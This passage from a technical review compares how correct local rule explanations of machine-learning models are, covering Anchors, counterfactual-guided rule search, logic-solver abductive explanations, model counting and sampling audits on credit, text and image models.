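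No input that gets the opposite prediction can satisfy a correct rule. For each such input, the rule must therefore contain at least one condition that the instance satisfies and the input fails. The theorem also implies that every counterfactual must break at least one condition in every correct rule. If {A, B} and {A, C} are both correct, for example, the loan applicant has to change either income or both debt and credit history to get the opposite prediction.

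With a complete list of counterfactuals, a program could find every correct rule by choosing conditions that cover all the lists. Programs that search for counterfactuals rarely return all of them, so Geng and colleagues build the rule in steps:

1. The program searches for an input that satisfies the current rule but gets the opposite prediction.
2. If it finds none, it accepts the rule as correct.
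3. If it finds some, it lists the conditions that each of them fails. It adds enough conditions to the rule to exclude them all, then returns to step 1.

In their example, a bank has refused a 50-year-old customer with four open accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000. The current rule is "if age is at most 50 and the customer has at least four accounts, then deny". The search finds two exceptions. One is a customer with five accounts and an income of 900, and the other has an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000. Adding "income is at most 500" excludes both. So does adding "at most four accounts" together with "debt is at least 10,000", but that rule has four conditions instead of three. If both rules pass the next search, the program returns the shorter one.

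This procedure checks whether a rule holds for all inputs by searching for one exception. The search can stop as soon as it finds one, and the exception shows which conditions the rule might be missing. A random sample without exceptions doesn't show this. The weakness is in step 2, because the search can fail even when exceptions exist.

### One thousand models with known rules

The three methods that Geng and colleagues tested differ in how they use counterfactuals:

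- GeneticRule doesn't use them. It recombines and extends candidate rules at random, and checks them against a dataset and, in most experiments, 1,000 artificial inputs.
- GeneticRuleCF adds a counterfactual search, which both suggests conditions and checks the finished rules.
- GreedyRuleCF relies on the counterfactual search alone and always extends the shortest candidate.

The two genetic methods score candidate rules for both correctness and length, but they avoid the false rules that a length penalty can produce. A rule with no known exceptions, however long, always scores higher than a rule with one. Length only decides between rules that are equally good in this respect.

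Geng and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 models using the features of a dataset on credit-card customers in Taiwan. Each model was a single rule with two, four, six or eight conditions. They sorted the explanations into exact matches, correct rules with redundant conditions, and rules that lacked a true condition and so had exceptions.

GeneticRuleCF and GreedyRuleCF found the exact rule every time, whatever its length. GeneticRule did so for the shorter rules, but 11% of its answers had exceptions when the true rule had eight conditions. Anchors returned a correct rule for 61.7% of the models with two conditions and 7.8% of those with six, and most of its correct rules had redundant conditions. The set-cover method, which checks rules only against a dataset, returned a correct rule for 44.6% of the models with two conditions and 1.3% of those with six. It never included a redundant condition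 but often left out necessary ones.

These results are a reason to be cautious about Anchors and set cover, but they don't measure how misleading the false rules were. Geng and colleagues counted how many rules had exceptions, but not how many exceptions each rule had. If 99% of inputs satisfy each of five independent conditions, a rule can omit all five and still have a precision of 0.95. Anchors is designed to accept such a rule, but it counts as a failure in this test.

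The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because the test included no models with "or" in them. Such models would be harder for a counterfactual search. When a model is a single list of necessary conditions, breaking any one of them changes the prediction, so a program could recover the whole list by changing one feature at a time. On the loan model, that approach would find only A.

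The test also did not require a method to find the model's cut-offs. Geng and colleagues' rules always use the instance's own value as the limit. If a model denies everyone with fewer than ten years of credit history and the applicant has three, the rule covers only people with at most three years.

### The same methods on real models

Geng and colleagues then explained decision trees trained on the Taiwanese credit data and the income data, and neural networks trained on the FICO credit data and on Yelp reviews. They used 100 instances from Yelp and 10,000 from each of the other datasets. Nobody knew the correct rules for these models, so the researchers ran a counterfactual program called GeCo on every explanation and counted the rule as correct if GeCo found no exception.

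On the income data, 97.4% of the set-cover rules and about 87% of the anchors had exceptions. GeneticRuleCF and GreedyRuleCF returned no rules with known exceptions on the income and credit data. On FICO, GeCo found exceptions to 9% of the rules from GeneticRuleCF and 1% of those from GreedyRuleCF. On Yelp, the figures were 16% and 23%, respectively.

GeCo, the program that tested the rules, had also helped to build them. GreedyRuleCF returns a rule only after GeCo has failed to find an exception, yet on Yelp a further check found exceptions to almost a quarter of these rules. Geng and colleagues explain that GeCo is unstable on the two harder datasets. A failed search on those datasets is therefore weak evidence that a rule is correct, and the true error rates may be higher than the measured ones. GeCo may be more reliable on the credit and income data, but an independent check would be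 more convincing.

The results for GeneticRule show how strict this standard is. On the credit data, 37.6% of its rules had exceptions, although each had passed a check against 1,000 artificial inputs. A rule that passes such a check is unlikely to have a precision much below 0.997, so most of these false rules were probably wrong about very few inputs. Those errors matter little to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a loan, but they may matter to an auditor looking for unequal treatment.

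Anchors also tended to include unnecessary conditions, usually three or four per rule on the real models, compared with one or two for GeneticRule. GreedyRuleCF included none, and its correct rules were always as short as possible. A rule can therefore contain several unnecessary conditions and still be false because a necessary one is missing.

Correct rules took longer to find on the larger problems. GreedyRuleCF was about five times as fast as Anchors on artificial models with eight conditions, but it needs many GeCo searches, each of which took about 0.09 seconds on the credit data and about 2 seconds on FICO and Yelp. GeneticRuleCF used 1/35 as many searches on Yelp, so it is more practical for large models.

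### What Anchors returns for simple text models

A proof can show exactly when a method fails, rather than how often it fails in an experiment. *A Sea of Words* contains such proofs for Anchors on text. The proofs cover models simple enough for a person to know which words matter. These models use only how often each word occurs, with more weight for words that are rare in the collection.

The proofs concern the official software's default way of altering a text, which differs from the method described in 2018. The software replaces each word outside the anchor with a placeholder, with probability 1/2 and independently of the other words. The models ignore the placeholder, so replacing a word is the same as deleting it. The proofs also assume an exhaustive search, which examines every possible anchor and returns the shortest one that reaches the precision threshold, or the most precise of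 the shortest if several tie. In the experiments, the exhaustive search and the official software returned the same anchors for simple rules.

Consider a model that rates a review as positive exactly when it contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!", Anchors correctly returns both words. But suppose that "very" occurs several times. If a needed word occurs m times and the anchor doesn't contain it, the chance that all its copies disappear is 1/2 to the power of m. For a model that requires a list of words, the precision of an anchor S is therefore

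$$\text{precision}(S) = \prod_{j \notin S} \left(1 - 2^{-m_j}\right)$$

where the product runs over the needed words that are not in S, and m_j is the number of times word j occurs.

If "very" occurs four times, the anchor "good" has a precision of 15/16, or 0.938, which is too low. If it occurs five times, the precision is 31/32, or 0.969, so "good" is precise enough alone and the search drops "very". In 100 runs, the official software's behavior matched the proof, apart from some random variation.

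The shorter rule is false, because the model rates a review with "good" but without "very" as negative. Anchors almost never generates such a review, since all five copies of "very" would have to be deleted at once. A word can therefore be left out of the explanation because the reviewer repeated it too often. With a threshold of 0.99, the same error occurs once the word appears seven times. Deleting every copy of a chosen word together, as LIME does, would solve the problem, because "good" alone would then have a precision of only 1/2.

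Other results for the exhaustive search are more reassuring. If the model accepts reviews that contain either "good" or both "not" and "bad", and a review contains all three words, the search returns "good", the shortest correct rule. It also never returns a word that the model ignores, but the official software can. For one model that gave the word "indie" a weight of zero, "indie" appeared in four of the ten anchors that the software returned most often over 100 runs, probably because its search is approximate.

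For linear models, Lopardo and colleagues give a formula for an anchor's approximate precision. Such a model adds up the weights of the words in a text, counting each copy, and predicts "positive" if the total exceeds zero. Let w_j be the contribution of one copy of word j, m_j the number of copies in the text, a_j the number of copies in the anchor, and w₀ a constant. After the random deletions, the total has mean μ and standard deviation σ, where

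$$\mu = w_0 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j (m_j + a_j) \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{4}\sum_j w_j^2 (m_j - a_j)$$

Word copies in the anchor are always kept, and each of the others is kept half the time. If the total roughly follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the anchor's precision is approximately Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Lopardo and colleagues prove that, under a condition on w₀, a search based on this approximation adds the words with the largest positive contributions until the anchor reaches the required precision, and never adds words that count against the prediction.

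The proven limit on the error of this approximation is too loose to be useful for ordinary reviews. The limit is at least 7.15 divided by the square root of the number of distinct words, so it can fall below 0.05 only for texts with more than 20,000 distinct words. The restaurant reviews in the experiments averaged 11 words. But in simulations the approximation was close even for short texts.

Lopardo and colleagues trained linear models on three sets of reviews to test whether the software follows the predicted order. They compared the words in each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words and scored the overlap from 0 to 1.

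| Reviews | All positive predictions | Predictions with a probability below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| IMDB films | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The overlap was low for confident predictions because the software picks one at random when several anchors qualify. These anchors are not necessarily wrong. The comparison treats one good answer as the only one, as does a test that accepts {A, B} and rejects {A, C}. For neural networks with 3 to 20 layers, the same ranking, using the network's local slopes instead of fixed weights, gave average overlaps of 0.45 to 0.76.

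### When the model has learned a different rule

In all these tests on artificial models, the researchers wrote the model or could read its rule directly. Many other tests use a rule only to label artificial data. Researchers train a model on the labeled data, generate an explanation of the model, and compare that explanation with the labeling rule. This method can test explanations of neural networks, but the network may have learned something other than the labeling rule.

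Suppose a researcher labels applicants with the loan rule, "A and (B or C)", and everyone with high debt in the training data has a low income. A network that denies a loan to everyone with high debt, and to everyone with both a low income and a short history, gets all of these labels right. {B} is a correct rule for this network, but the evaluator marks it as false because it lacks A, which the labeling rule requires. The evaluator marks {A, B} as fully correct, although A is redundant for this network.

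*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes how, when an explanation scores badly, the evaluator can't tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault. For example, the OpenXAI benchmark uses artificial data that form clusters, each with its own list of relevant features. One cluster's list leaves out a feature that a network trained on the data uses to separate that cluster from its neighbours. An explanation that names this feature is faithful to the network but scores lower for including it.

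High accuracy shows that a model has learned the right rule only if no other rule fits the data equally well. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, accepts a comparison with artificial data as a test of fidelity when the way the data were made defines a unique reason for each label. The loan data above do not meet this requirement because they contain no one with high debt and a good income. More test cases from the same source would not distinguish the two rules, since both give the correct answer for all of them.

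Overall accuracy can be misleading even when the data cover every case. A rule with eight conditions applies to one input in 256 if every feature is equally likely to be yes or no. A network that never applies the rule is still right 99.6% of the time, so the evaluator has to measure accuracy on the inputs that satisfy the rule and on inputs that fail just one of its conditions.

The same objection applies to the synthetic test in which sufficient rules beat Anchors, though the forest in that test had learned the labels almost perfectly.

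### Taking the truth from the model

Writing the model by hand ensures that it follows the known rule, so if an explanation doesn't match that rule, the fault lies with the explanation method. However, handwritten models are less realistic than trained ones. GreedyRuleCF recovered every handwritten rule, but almost a quarter of its rules for the Yelp network had exceptions. The difference is not all due to the kind of model, because the Yelp data also have more features than the credit data. Still, success on handwritten rules doesn't guarantee success on a large network.

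The advantage also disappears if someone uses a handwritten classifier only to label data, because a researcher who trains a new model on that data has to check what the model learned. teex's *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations* describes a tool that uses Guidotti's method this way, and notes that the method's original purpose was to generate classifiers.

Akhavan Rahnama prefers to train a model that people can read and take the correct explanation directly from it. In a logistic regression, for example, each feature's contribution to the log-odds of the prediction is its weight multiplied by its value. For rule explanations, the model can be a decision tree, as in the LOREsa test on 700 artificial datasets. Any disagreement between the explanation and the tree is then an error by the explainer. Akhavan Rahnama concedes that a method that explains simple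 models well may still fail on the complicated models that people need explained.

A third approach keeps the neural network and measures what it does. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, change one feature at a time and record how much the network's output changes. The true importance of feature j for instance x is

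$$g_j = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus j})$$

where f(x) is the network's output and the input in the last term is the same except that feature j is slightly lower. The calculation uses the trained network, not the formula behind the labels, so it gives a valid answer even if the network is inaccurate.

The tabular test used three features, each with a value between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label was positive if a weighted sum of sine functions of the features exceeded 0.6. A small neural network was trained on about four million examples. The measured importances of the features, taken as the true ones, were then compared with the estimates from six explanation methods, using two scores. Similarity takes the smaller of the true and estimated importance for each feature and adds these values up; its best value is 1. Divergence measures how far apart the two sets of importances are, and its best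 value is 0.

| Method | Similarity | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 | 0.092 |
| LORE | 0.784 | 1.204 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | 1.983 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | 2.011 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 | 2.315 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 3.806 |

LORE came second, ahead of LIME and a version of SHAP, and was the best of the methods that only query the model. Gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT use the network's internals. But Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scored feature weights derived from LORE's output rather than its rules. The conversion removed the rules' cut-offs and the claim that certain conditions are enough for the prediction. They did not test Anchors.

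Gradient's near-perfect score follows almost directly from how the test defines importance. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount, and the test calculates true importance by lowering each feature by 0.01. The other methods score lower partly because they measure different things.

The definition can even favour a false rule. In the loan model, suppose one step down changes a feature from yes to no. If an applicant has yes for all four features, only changing income (A) alters the decision, so the true importances are 1 for A and 0 for the rest. An explanation that gives all its weight to A therefore has a similarity of 1, while one that divides its weight equally between A and B has a similarity of 1/2, although {A, B} is a correct rule and {A} is not.

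LORE's rules could have been checked directly in this experiment. Three features with 101 possible values each give about 1.03 million inputs, so a program could have queried the network on all of them and counted every exception to every rule.

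## Exact checks with logic solvers

A program can query a model on every possible input if there are three features with about a hundred values each, but not if there are 34 features. A logic solver can often determine whether a rule has exceptions without checking every input individually. It uses the model's internal structure, so the check requires access to the model itself, not only its predictions.

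### Writing a model as a formula

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) does this for boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees. Suppose the bank's loan model has three trees with one question each and denies the loan if the total score is above 0.

| Tree | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|
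| A: low income? | −1 | −5 |
| B: high debt? | 2 | 0 |
| C: short credit history? | 2 | 0 |

A low-income applicant with one other problem scores 1 and is denied. A low-income applicant with no other problem scores −1, and so does someone with a good income and both other problems. These trees therefore make the same decisions as the loan model used so far.

Each path through a tree becomes an if-then statement about that tree's score. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the three scores and v is their total, the whole model is the formula

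$$
\begin{aligned}
&(A \to r_1 = -1) \wedge (\neg A \to r_1 = -5) \wedge (B \to r_2 = 2) \wedge (\neg B \to r_2 = 0) \\
&\wedge (C \to r_3 = 2) \wedge (\neg C \to r_3 = 0) \wedge (v = r_1 + r_2 + r_3)
\end{aligned}
$$

where → means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". In larger trees a path contains several questions, which all go to the left of the arrow. A question about a number, such as "is debt below 12,000?", gets its own yes/no variable.

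To check the rule {A}, the program adds the statements that A is true and that v ≤ 0, which means that the model approves the loan. The solver then searches for values that make all the statements true at once. Low income sets r₁ to −1, so the other two scores can add up to at most 1. Each of them is either 0 or 2, so both must be 0. The solver returns an applicant with a low income but neither high debt nor a short credit history. This counterexample proves that {A} is wrong, and a single query to the model confirms it.

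For {A, B}, the first two scores add up to 1 and the third is never negative, so the total can't be 0 or less. The solver reports that no values work, which proves that {A, B} has no exceptions. When a counterfactual search like those Geng and colleagues relied on finds no exceptions, that doesn't prove there are none.

Ignatiev and colleagues used Z3, a solver that handles both logic and arithmetic. In the worst case, a solver's running time grows exponentially with the size of the formula. But Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, points out that solvers for formulas with only true/false variables routinely solve formulas with millions of them.

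### Trimming and repairing rules

Solvers can also produce rules. Let F be the set of all possible inputs. A set of features S is an abductive explanation of the prediction for instance x if

$$
\forall z \in F:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} z_i = x_i\Big) \to f(z) = f(x)
$$

and no smaller subset of S has the same property. In other words, the instance's values for the features in S form a correct rule with no redundant conditions. The name comes from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to facts that would account for it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, applied the idea to predictions. The guarantee covers only the predicted class, as *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) makes clear. An applicant who satisfies the rule will be refused, but the model's estimated probability of a denial could be 0.51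 or 0.99.

A program trims a correct rule by deleting redundant conditions one at a time, as described earlier, and the solver tests the rule after each deletion. If the program tries deleting B first, {A, B, C} becomes {A, C}.

To repair {A}, the program starts from all four of the applicant's features and tries to delete the ones outside the original rule first. It can delete B, must then keep C, and can delete D. It tests A last and must keep it, so the repaired rule is again {A, C}. If it had tested C before B, the result would have been {A, B}. Testing the original conditions last gives them the best chance of being kept, but Ignatiev and colleagues don't guarantee that the repair is the smallest possible change.

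Their own example is a model that sorts animals into seven classes with seven trees that each test one feature. For a pit viper, Anchors returned "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, so reptile". A toad also fits that description, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The repaired rule requires no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. It keeps only two of the four original conditions because the model never uses hair or teeth. The anchor therefore included irrelevant conditions and omitted ones it needed. The scores in the seven trees also show that "venomous" could replace "tail", so the pit viper has two abductive explanations, like the loan applicant.

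Trimming helps even when the model is a single decision tree. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a small tree in which six of the eight paths contain redundant conditions, and one path tests five features when two are enough. In a decision list, by contrast, a rule can have too few conditions to explain a prediction correctly. The first rule that matches determines the prediction, so a later rule applies only to inputs that no earlier rule matches. The later rule may be false if it is stated without the conditions that kept the earlier rules from applying.

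### How many anchors have exceptions

Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees on five datasets, with 50 trees per class and a depth of three. They explained every distinct case with Anchors and checked each rule with the solver. The last two columns of the table give average numbers of conditions. COMPAS is a dataset about defendants' risk of reoffending, and the other re-arrest data are those Ribeiro and colleagues used.

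| Dataset | Cases | Anchors with exceptions | Correct but redundant | Correct and not redundant | Length of anchors | Length of shortest correct rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Income | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| COMPAS | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Re-arrest | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
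| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

The share of anchors with exceptions rises with the gap between the anchors' length and the length of a correct rule. Anchors are nearly always correct on the Lending Club data, where a correct rule needs little more than one condition. On the German credit data, a correct rule needs more than six conditions, and almost no anchor is correct. An anchor shorter than the shortest correct rule must have exceptions, so in many cases stopping the search early guaranteed an incorrect anchor.

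A rule can also have exceptions because it uses the wrong features, even when it is long enough. LIME's users must set the number of features it reports, and Ignatiev and colleagues set it to the length of a correct rule for the same case. When they treated the reported features as a rule, 85.3% of these rules had exceptions on the German credit data and 24.0% on the Lending Club data.

The low figures for redundancy count only anchors without exceptions, so they can understate how often anchors contain unnecessary conditions. A rule like the one about the pit viper would be counted as wrong, not as redundant. On the re-arrest data, few anchors were correct, and two-thirds of those had at least one unnecessary condition.

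Marques-Silva's 2023 paper repeats the percentages from the 2019 work under the headings "incorrect", "redundant" and "correct", so they don't count as a second experiment.

### How often an anchor fails

An anchor with even one counterexample goes in the first column, whether it fails for one input in a million or for most of them. If every combination of the yes/no features in the animal model is equally common, the anchor for the pit viper is right for only 3 of every 32 inputs it covers. Finding such figures for larger models takes model counting, which counts the solutions of a formula (logicians call each solution a "model") instead of looking for one. The program counts the inputs that satisfy the rule, then counts how many of those get the stated prediction, and divides the second number by the first.

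Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues did this for binarised neural networks in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. All the weights and signals in such a network are −1 or 1, so it can be translated into a formula with only yes/no variables. The networks were small, with about 25 neurons per layer, but the formula for the income data still had 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses. Exact counting was infeasible, so they used an approximate counter. At its default setting, the counter guarantees only an 80% probability that a count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true value, but its error in earlier tests was about 4%.

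They computed anchors for 300 cases from each of three datasets, with the usual threshold of 0.95. The anchors' reported precision averaged above 0.99. The table shows the average difference between the reported precision and the precision found by counting. Nearby inputs are those that satisfy the rule and differ from the instance in at most half of the other features.

| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, nearby inputs |
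|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Re-arrest | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Income | 0.34 | 0.20 |

If the gaps nearly all go in the same direction, an average anchor on the income data is wrong for about a third of the possible inputs it covers. Counting only nearby inputs helps, but a gap of 0.2 is still far more than the one error in twenty that the threshold allows.

Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors' own estimates are unrealistically high for some datasets. As with the loan rule {B}, much of the gap may come from the choice of distribution rather than from careless sampling. The count weights every combination of values equally, while Anchors' perturbed rows do not.

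### The dispute over which inputs count

Both sides accept the counterexamples but disagree about whether they matter. Critics cite the 2018 paper, which describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". Marques-Silva argues that if an anchor is defined this way, it should pass the test for an abductive explanation, and most anchors fail it. He also warns that an explanation with exceptions can fit both a declined loan and an approved one, as {A} does.

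In its defence, Anchors is designed to produce rules with high precision under a stated distribution, not rules without exceptions. Ignatiev and colleagues themselves say it isn't surprising that most rules built for a neighbourhood fail over the whole space. The solver may also search inputs that would never occur, such as an unmarried husband, and Marques-Silva concedes that this is a possible criticism of the 2019 figures.

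Some evidence suggests that the exceptions are rare in practice. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compares anchors with exact rules for random forests. On the income data, anchors had about 3 conditions, a precision of 0.99 and a coverage of 0.36. The exact rules had about 19 conditions and a coverage of 0.03. The 16 or so extra conditions raised measured precision by at most one percentage point, and the rules applied to a twelfth as many people.

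The loan model shows that both sides are partly right. If every low-income applicant on file has high debt or a short history, {A} has no exceptions in the data, but the solver will still return a low-income applicant with little debt and a long history as a counterexample. Unlike the unmarried husband, such a person could exist. If a graduate with a modest first salary and a well-managed credit card applies next month, {A} will be wrong about them.

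Defenders of Anchors can't consistently dismiss inputs for being unlikely, because the method's own perturbed rows can include both the applicant who is missing from the file and a husband listed as unmarried.

### Ruling out impossible inputs

A solver can leave out impossible inputs if someone describes them. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, add a formula φ that holds for every input considered possible. A rule then counts as correct if

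$$
\forall z \in F:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} z_i = x_i\Big) \to \big(\varphi(z) \to f(z) = f(x)\big)
$$

Exceptions that violate φ no longer count. To build φ, their program searches the training data for short rules that every example satisfies, such as "if the relationship is husband, then the person is married".

The test covered 62 versions of 24 datasets and three types of model. The first two columns of numbers show the average share of anchors that were correct. The last two show the average length of the shortest correct rules on the income data.

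| Model | Anchors correct, all inputs | Anchors correct, with φ | Rule length, all inputs | Rule length, with φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 24.0% | 73.9% | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Binarised networks | 6.6% | 70.1% | 7.5 | 3.0 |

The critics' figures therefore depend heavily on inputs that never appear in the data. For boosted trees, about two-thirds of the anchors that had failed now passed. But more than a quarter of all anchors still had an exception that broke none of the known rules, so impossible inputs don't account for all the failures.

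The correct rules became much shorter because they no longer had to mention that a husband is married. On the re-arrest data, the average rule for boosted trees fell from 6.0 conditions to 4.0. Counterfactuals became longer because changing one feature often produces an impossible combination. For example, changing a separated man listed as "not in family" to married also requires changing his family entry. For boosted trees on the income data, the average number of changes rose from 1.1 to 2.1.

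SHAP did better than Anchors on this test. Once φ was added, 93.8% of SHAP's explanations for boosted trees were correct. Yu and colleagues counted every feature that pushed towards the prediction as part of SHAP's explanation, which produces long rules, and most of the correct explanations contained redundant features.

All of this depends on φ being true. The program would also learn from the bank's file that "if income is low and debt is not high, then the credit history is short". With that rule in φ, {A} passes as correct because the graduate counts as impossible. On average, the program found about 2,000 rules per dataset, and a typical rule held for about 99% of new cases. If those averages applied to a single dataset, a new customer would break about 20 rules, although the violations probably cluster on unusual people. Anyone who breaks even one rule counts as impossible, so an auditor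 looking for unfair treatment of unusual customers would exclude those customers from the check.

Yu and colleagues partly remedy this with a second pass, which deletes the rules in φ that a given explanation doesn't need and shows the user the rest. A bank employee can then accept that husbands are married and reject the claim about low-income applicants.

### Which models a solver can handle

A refused applicant can't run any of these checks, because the checks require the model's trees or weights. Someone who can only query the model could train a surrogate and explain the surrogate's predictions exactly, but the guarantee would not necessarily extend to the bank's model.

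Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle for tree ensembles. Checking an anchor took Ignatiev and colleagues between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. Repairing or trimming one took longer, and finding the shortest correct rule on the German credit data took about a minute. Later translations of tree ensembles into logic are faster. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes one that turns a random forest's paths and the majority vote of its trees into a purely Boolean formula. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) reports that two exact methods for tree ensembles run faster than Anchors, although the problem is NP-hard. In tests by Yu and colleagues, computing an exact rule for boosted trees took 0.08 seconds, while computing an anchor took 0.35 seconds.

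Exact rules can also be short. *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy* (2026) used Z3 to explain a boosted-tree model's predictions for 120 cases, and every explanation had fewer than ten features.

Neural networks are much harder to check. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the check by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network gives a range of outputs that is certain to contain the original's, so a rule that holds for it also holds for the original. If the rule fails on the smaller network, the program tries the counterexample on the original. If it isn't a counterexample there, the program splits some of the merged neurons and checks again. This cut the average time by 36% to 56%, but an explanation still took about two minutes for a handwritten digit and nearly three hours for a traffic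 sign.

They also checked anchors for 100 images from each of three datasets. Only 25% of the anchors for handwritten digits were sufficient, 17% of those for traffic signs, and 3% of those for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. These exceptions differ in kind from the unmarried husband, because the verifier allowed only small changes to the pixels outside the anchor, and the altered images look almost the same as the originals. The Anchors method covers whole patches with other pictures, so it never tries such changes. A random change of this size might almost never alter the prediction, but an attacker could look for one that does.

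*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives up exactness to handle larger networks. Its program quickly computes upper and lower bounds on the network's output. If the prediction holds throughout those bounds, the rule is proved. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, and a pixel may stay in the explanation unnecessarily. The bounds also cover the combined effect of many pixels, so the program can drop several at once. Testing pixels separately wouldn't justify this, because two pixels may each be safe to drop alone but not together, like the loan applicant's debt and credit history.

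For one traffic-sign network, this took 7.4 seconds and left 322 pixels in the explanation, compared with 185 seconds and 338 pixels for the best earlier method. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10. The bounds get looser as networks get deeper. The guarantees cover only tiny changes. In the main tests, each pixel outside the explanation could move by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. A rule proved this way can still fail for a picture that matches it on all 322 pixels but differs more elsewhere.

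## Sampling tests on real data

An auditor who can query a bank's model but cannot see inside it can check how often a rule holds for real cases not used to build it, run the method again to see whether the rule changes, and look for contradictions between the rules that different people received. These tests can expose a bad rule, but they cannot prove that a rule has no exceptions. The auditor cannot use a logic solver, which needs the model's internals, or compare the explanation with a known rule, because a model trained on real customer data has none.

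### Counting matches on held-out cases

To estimate a rule's precision, the auditor takes real cases that were not used to build the rule, picks out those that satisfy it, and queries the model on each. Dasgupta and colleagues did this for two anchors that explain the prediction that a 38-year-old farm worker earns at most $50,000. The anchors differ because the search used a different precision threshold for each.

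| Precision threshold | Held-out cases covered | Same prediction | Held-out precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,438 | 7,049 | 0.948 |
| 0.95 | 1,690 | 1,655 | 0.979 |

The stricter threshold raised precision by three percentage points and cut the number of people covered by 77%. Both rules cover enough people to make the precision estimates reliable: the 95% confidence interval is 0.942 to 0.953 for the looser threshold and 0.971 to 0.985 for the stricter one.

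Most rules with low coverage cannot be tested this well. Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, give an example from the diagnosis of childhood leukaemia. One of their rules uses three cell markers to predict that a patient has no genetic aberrations. It covers 15 patients, two of whom are exceptions, so the observed precision is 13/15, or 0.87. The ends of the exact 95% interval, p_L and p_U, solve

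$$\sum_{i=13}^{15}\binom{15}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{15-i} = 0.025 \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{13}\binom{15}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{15-i} = 0.025$$

The lower limit, p_L, is 0.60. At that rate, 13 or more matches among the 15 patients would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit, p_U, is 0.98, at which 13 or fewer matches would be equally rare. The rule could therefore be wrong about anywhere from one patient in fifty to two in five. The calculation assumes that these 15 patients had no influence on the rule. If the program chose the rule's conditions to fit them, the observed rate of 13 out of 15, or 0.87, is probably too high.

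An auditor needs about 290 covered cases to estimate a precision near 0.95 to within 2.5 percentage points. If a rule covers 1% of customers, getting that many cases takes about 29,000 held-out customers. Kozielski and colleagues show an anchor for a credit decision with ten conditions, including the applicant's sex, job, housing and savings. It covers 0.8% of the high-risk class, which would be two people in a class of 250. Its measured precision is 1, but two matches out of two are compatible with a true precision as low as 0.16.

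Even with a large sample, a rule's held-out precision can be close to 1 while exceptions to the rule remain elsewhere in the input space. Geng and colleagues found this for most anchors on the income data.

### How artificial inputs change the result

An auditor who runs out of real cases can generate more, but the measured precision then depends on how they are generated. *GANchors* (David, Keane and Noh, 2019) tested this for images. Anchors puts unrelated pictures behind a rule's patches, and *GANchors* replaced these with samples from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce new images that resemble its training data.

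Their program searches for generated images that closely match the anchor's patches, then inserts the original patches. For a handwritten 2, the classifier receives complete digits that contain the chosen strokes, rather than different digits with those strokes pasted on. The researchers explained one test image of each digit three times, with 15 patches per image. They tried starting the search from random points and from points suggested by a second network.

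| Source of the background | Precision | Patches in the anchor | Minutes per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other pictures | 0.982 | 4.2 | 0.08 |
| GAN, random start | 0.987 | 1.87 | 4.46 |
| GAN, suggested start | 0.993 | 1.63 | 1.62 |

The anchors became less than half as long, yet their measured precision rose. The classifier was the same throughout, so the change came from the artificial images. If a certain curve occurs only in 2s, the GAN will complete it as a 2 nearly every time. The classifier then predicts "2" even if it doesn't use the curve and relies on another part of the digit. David and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the explanation, because a patch may only be correlated with the pixels the classifier relies on.

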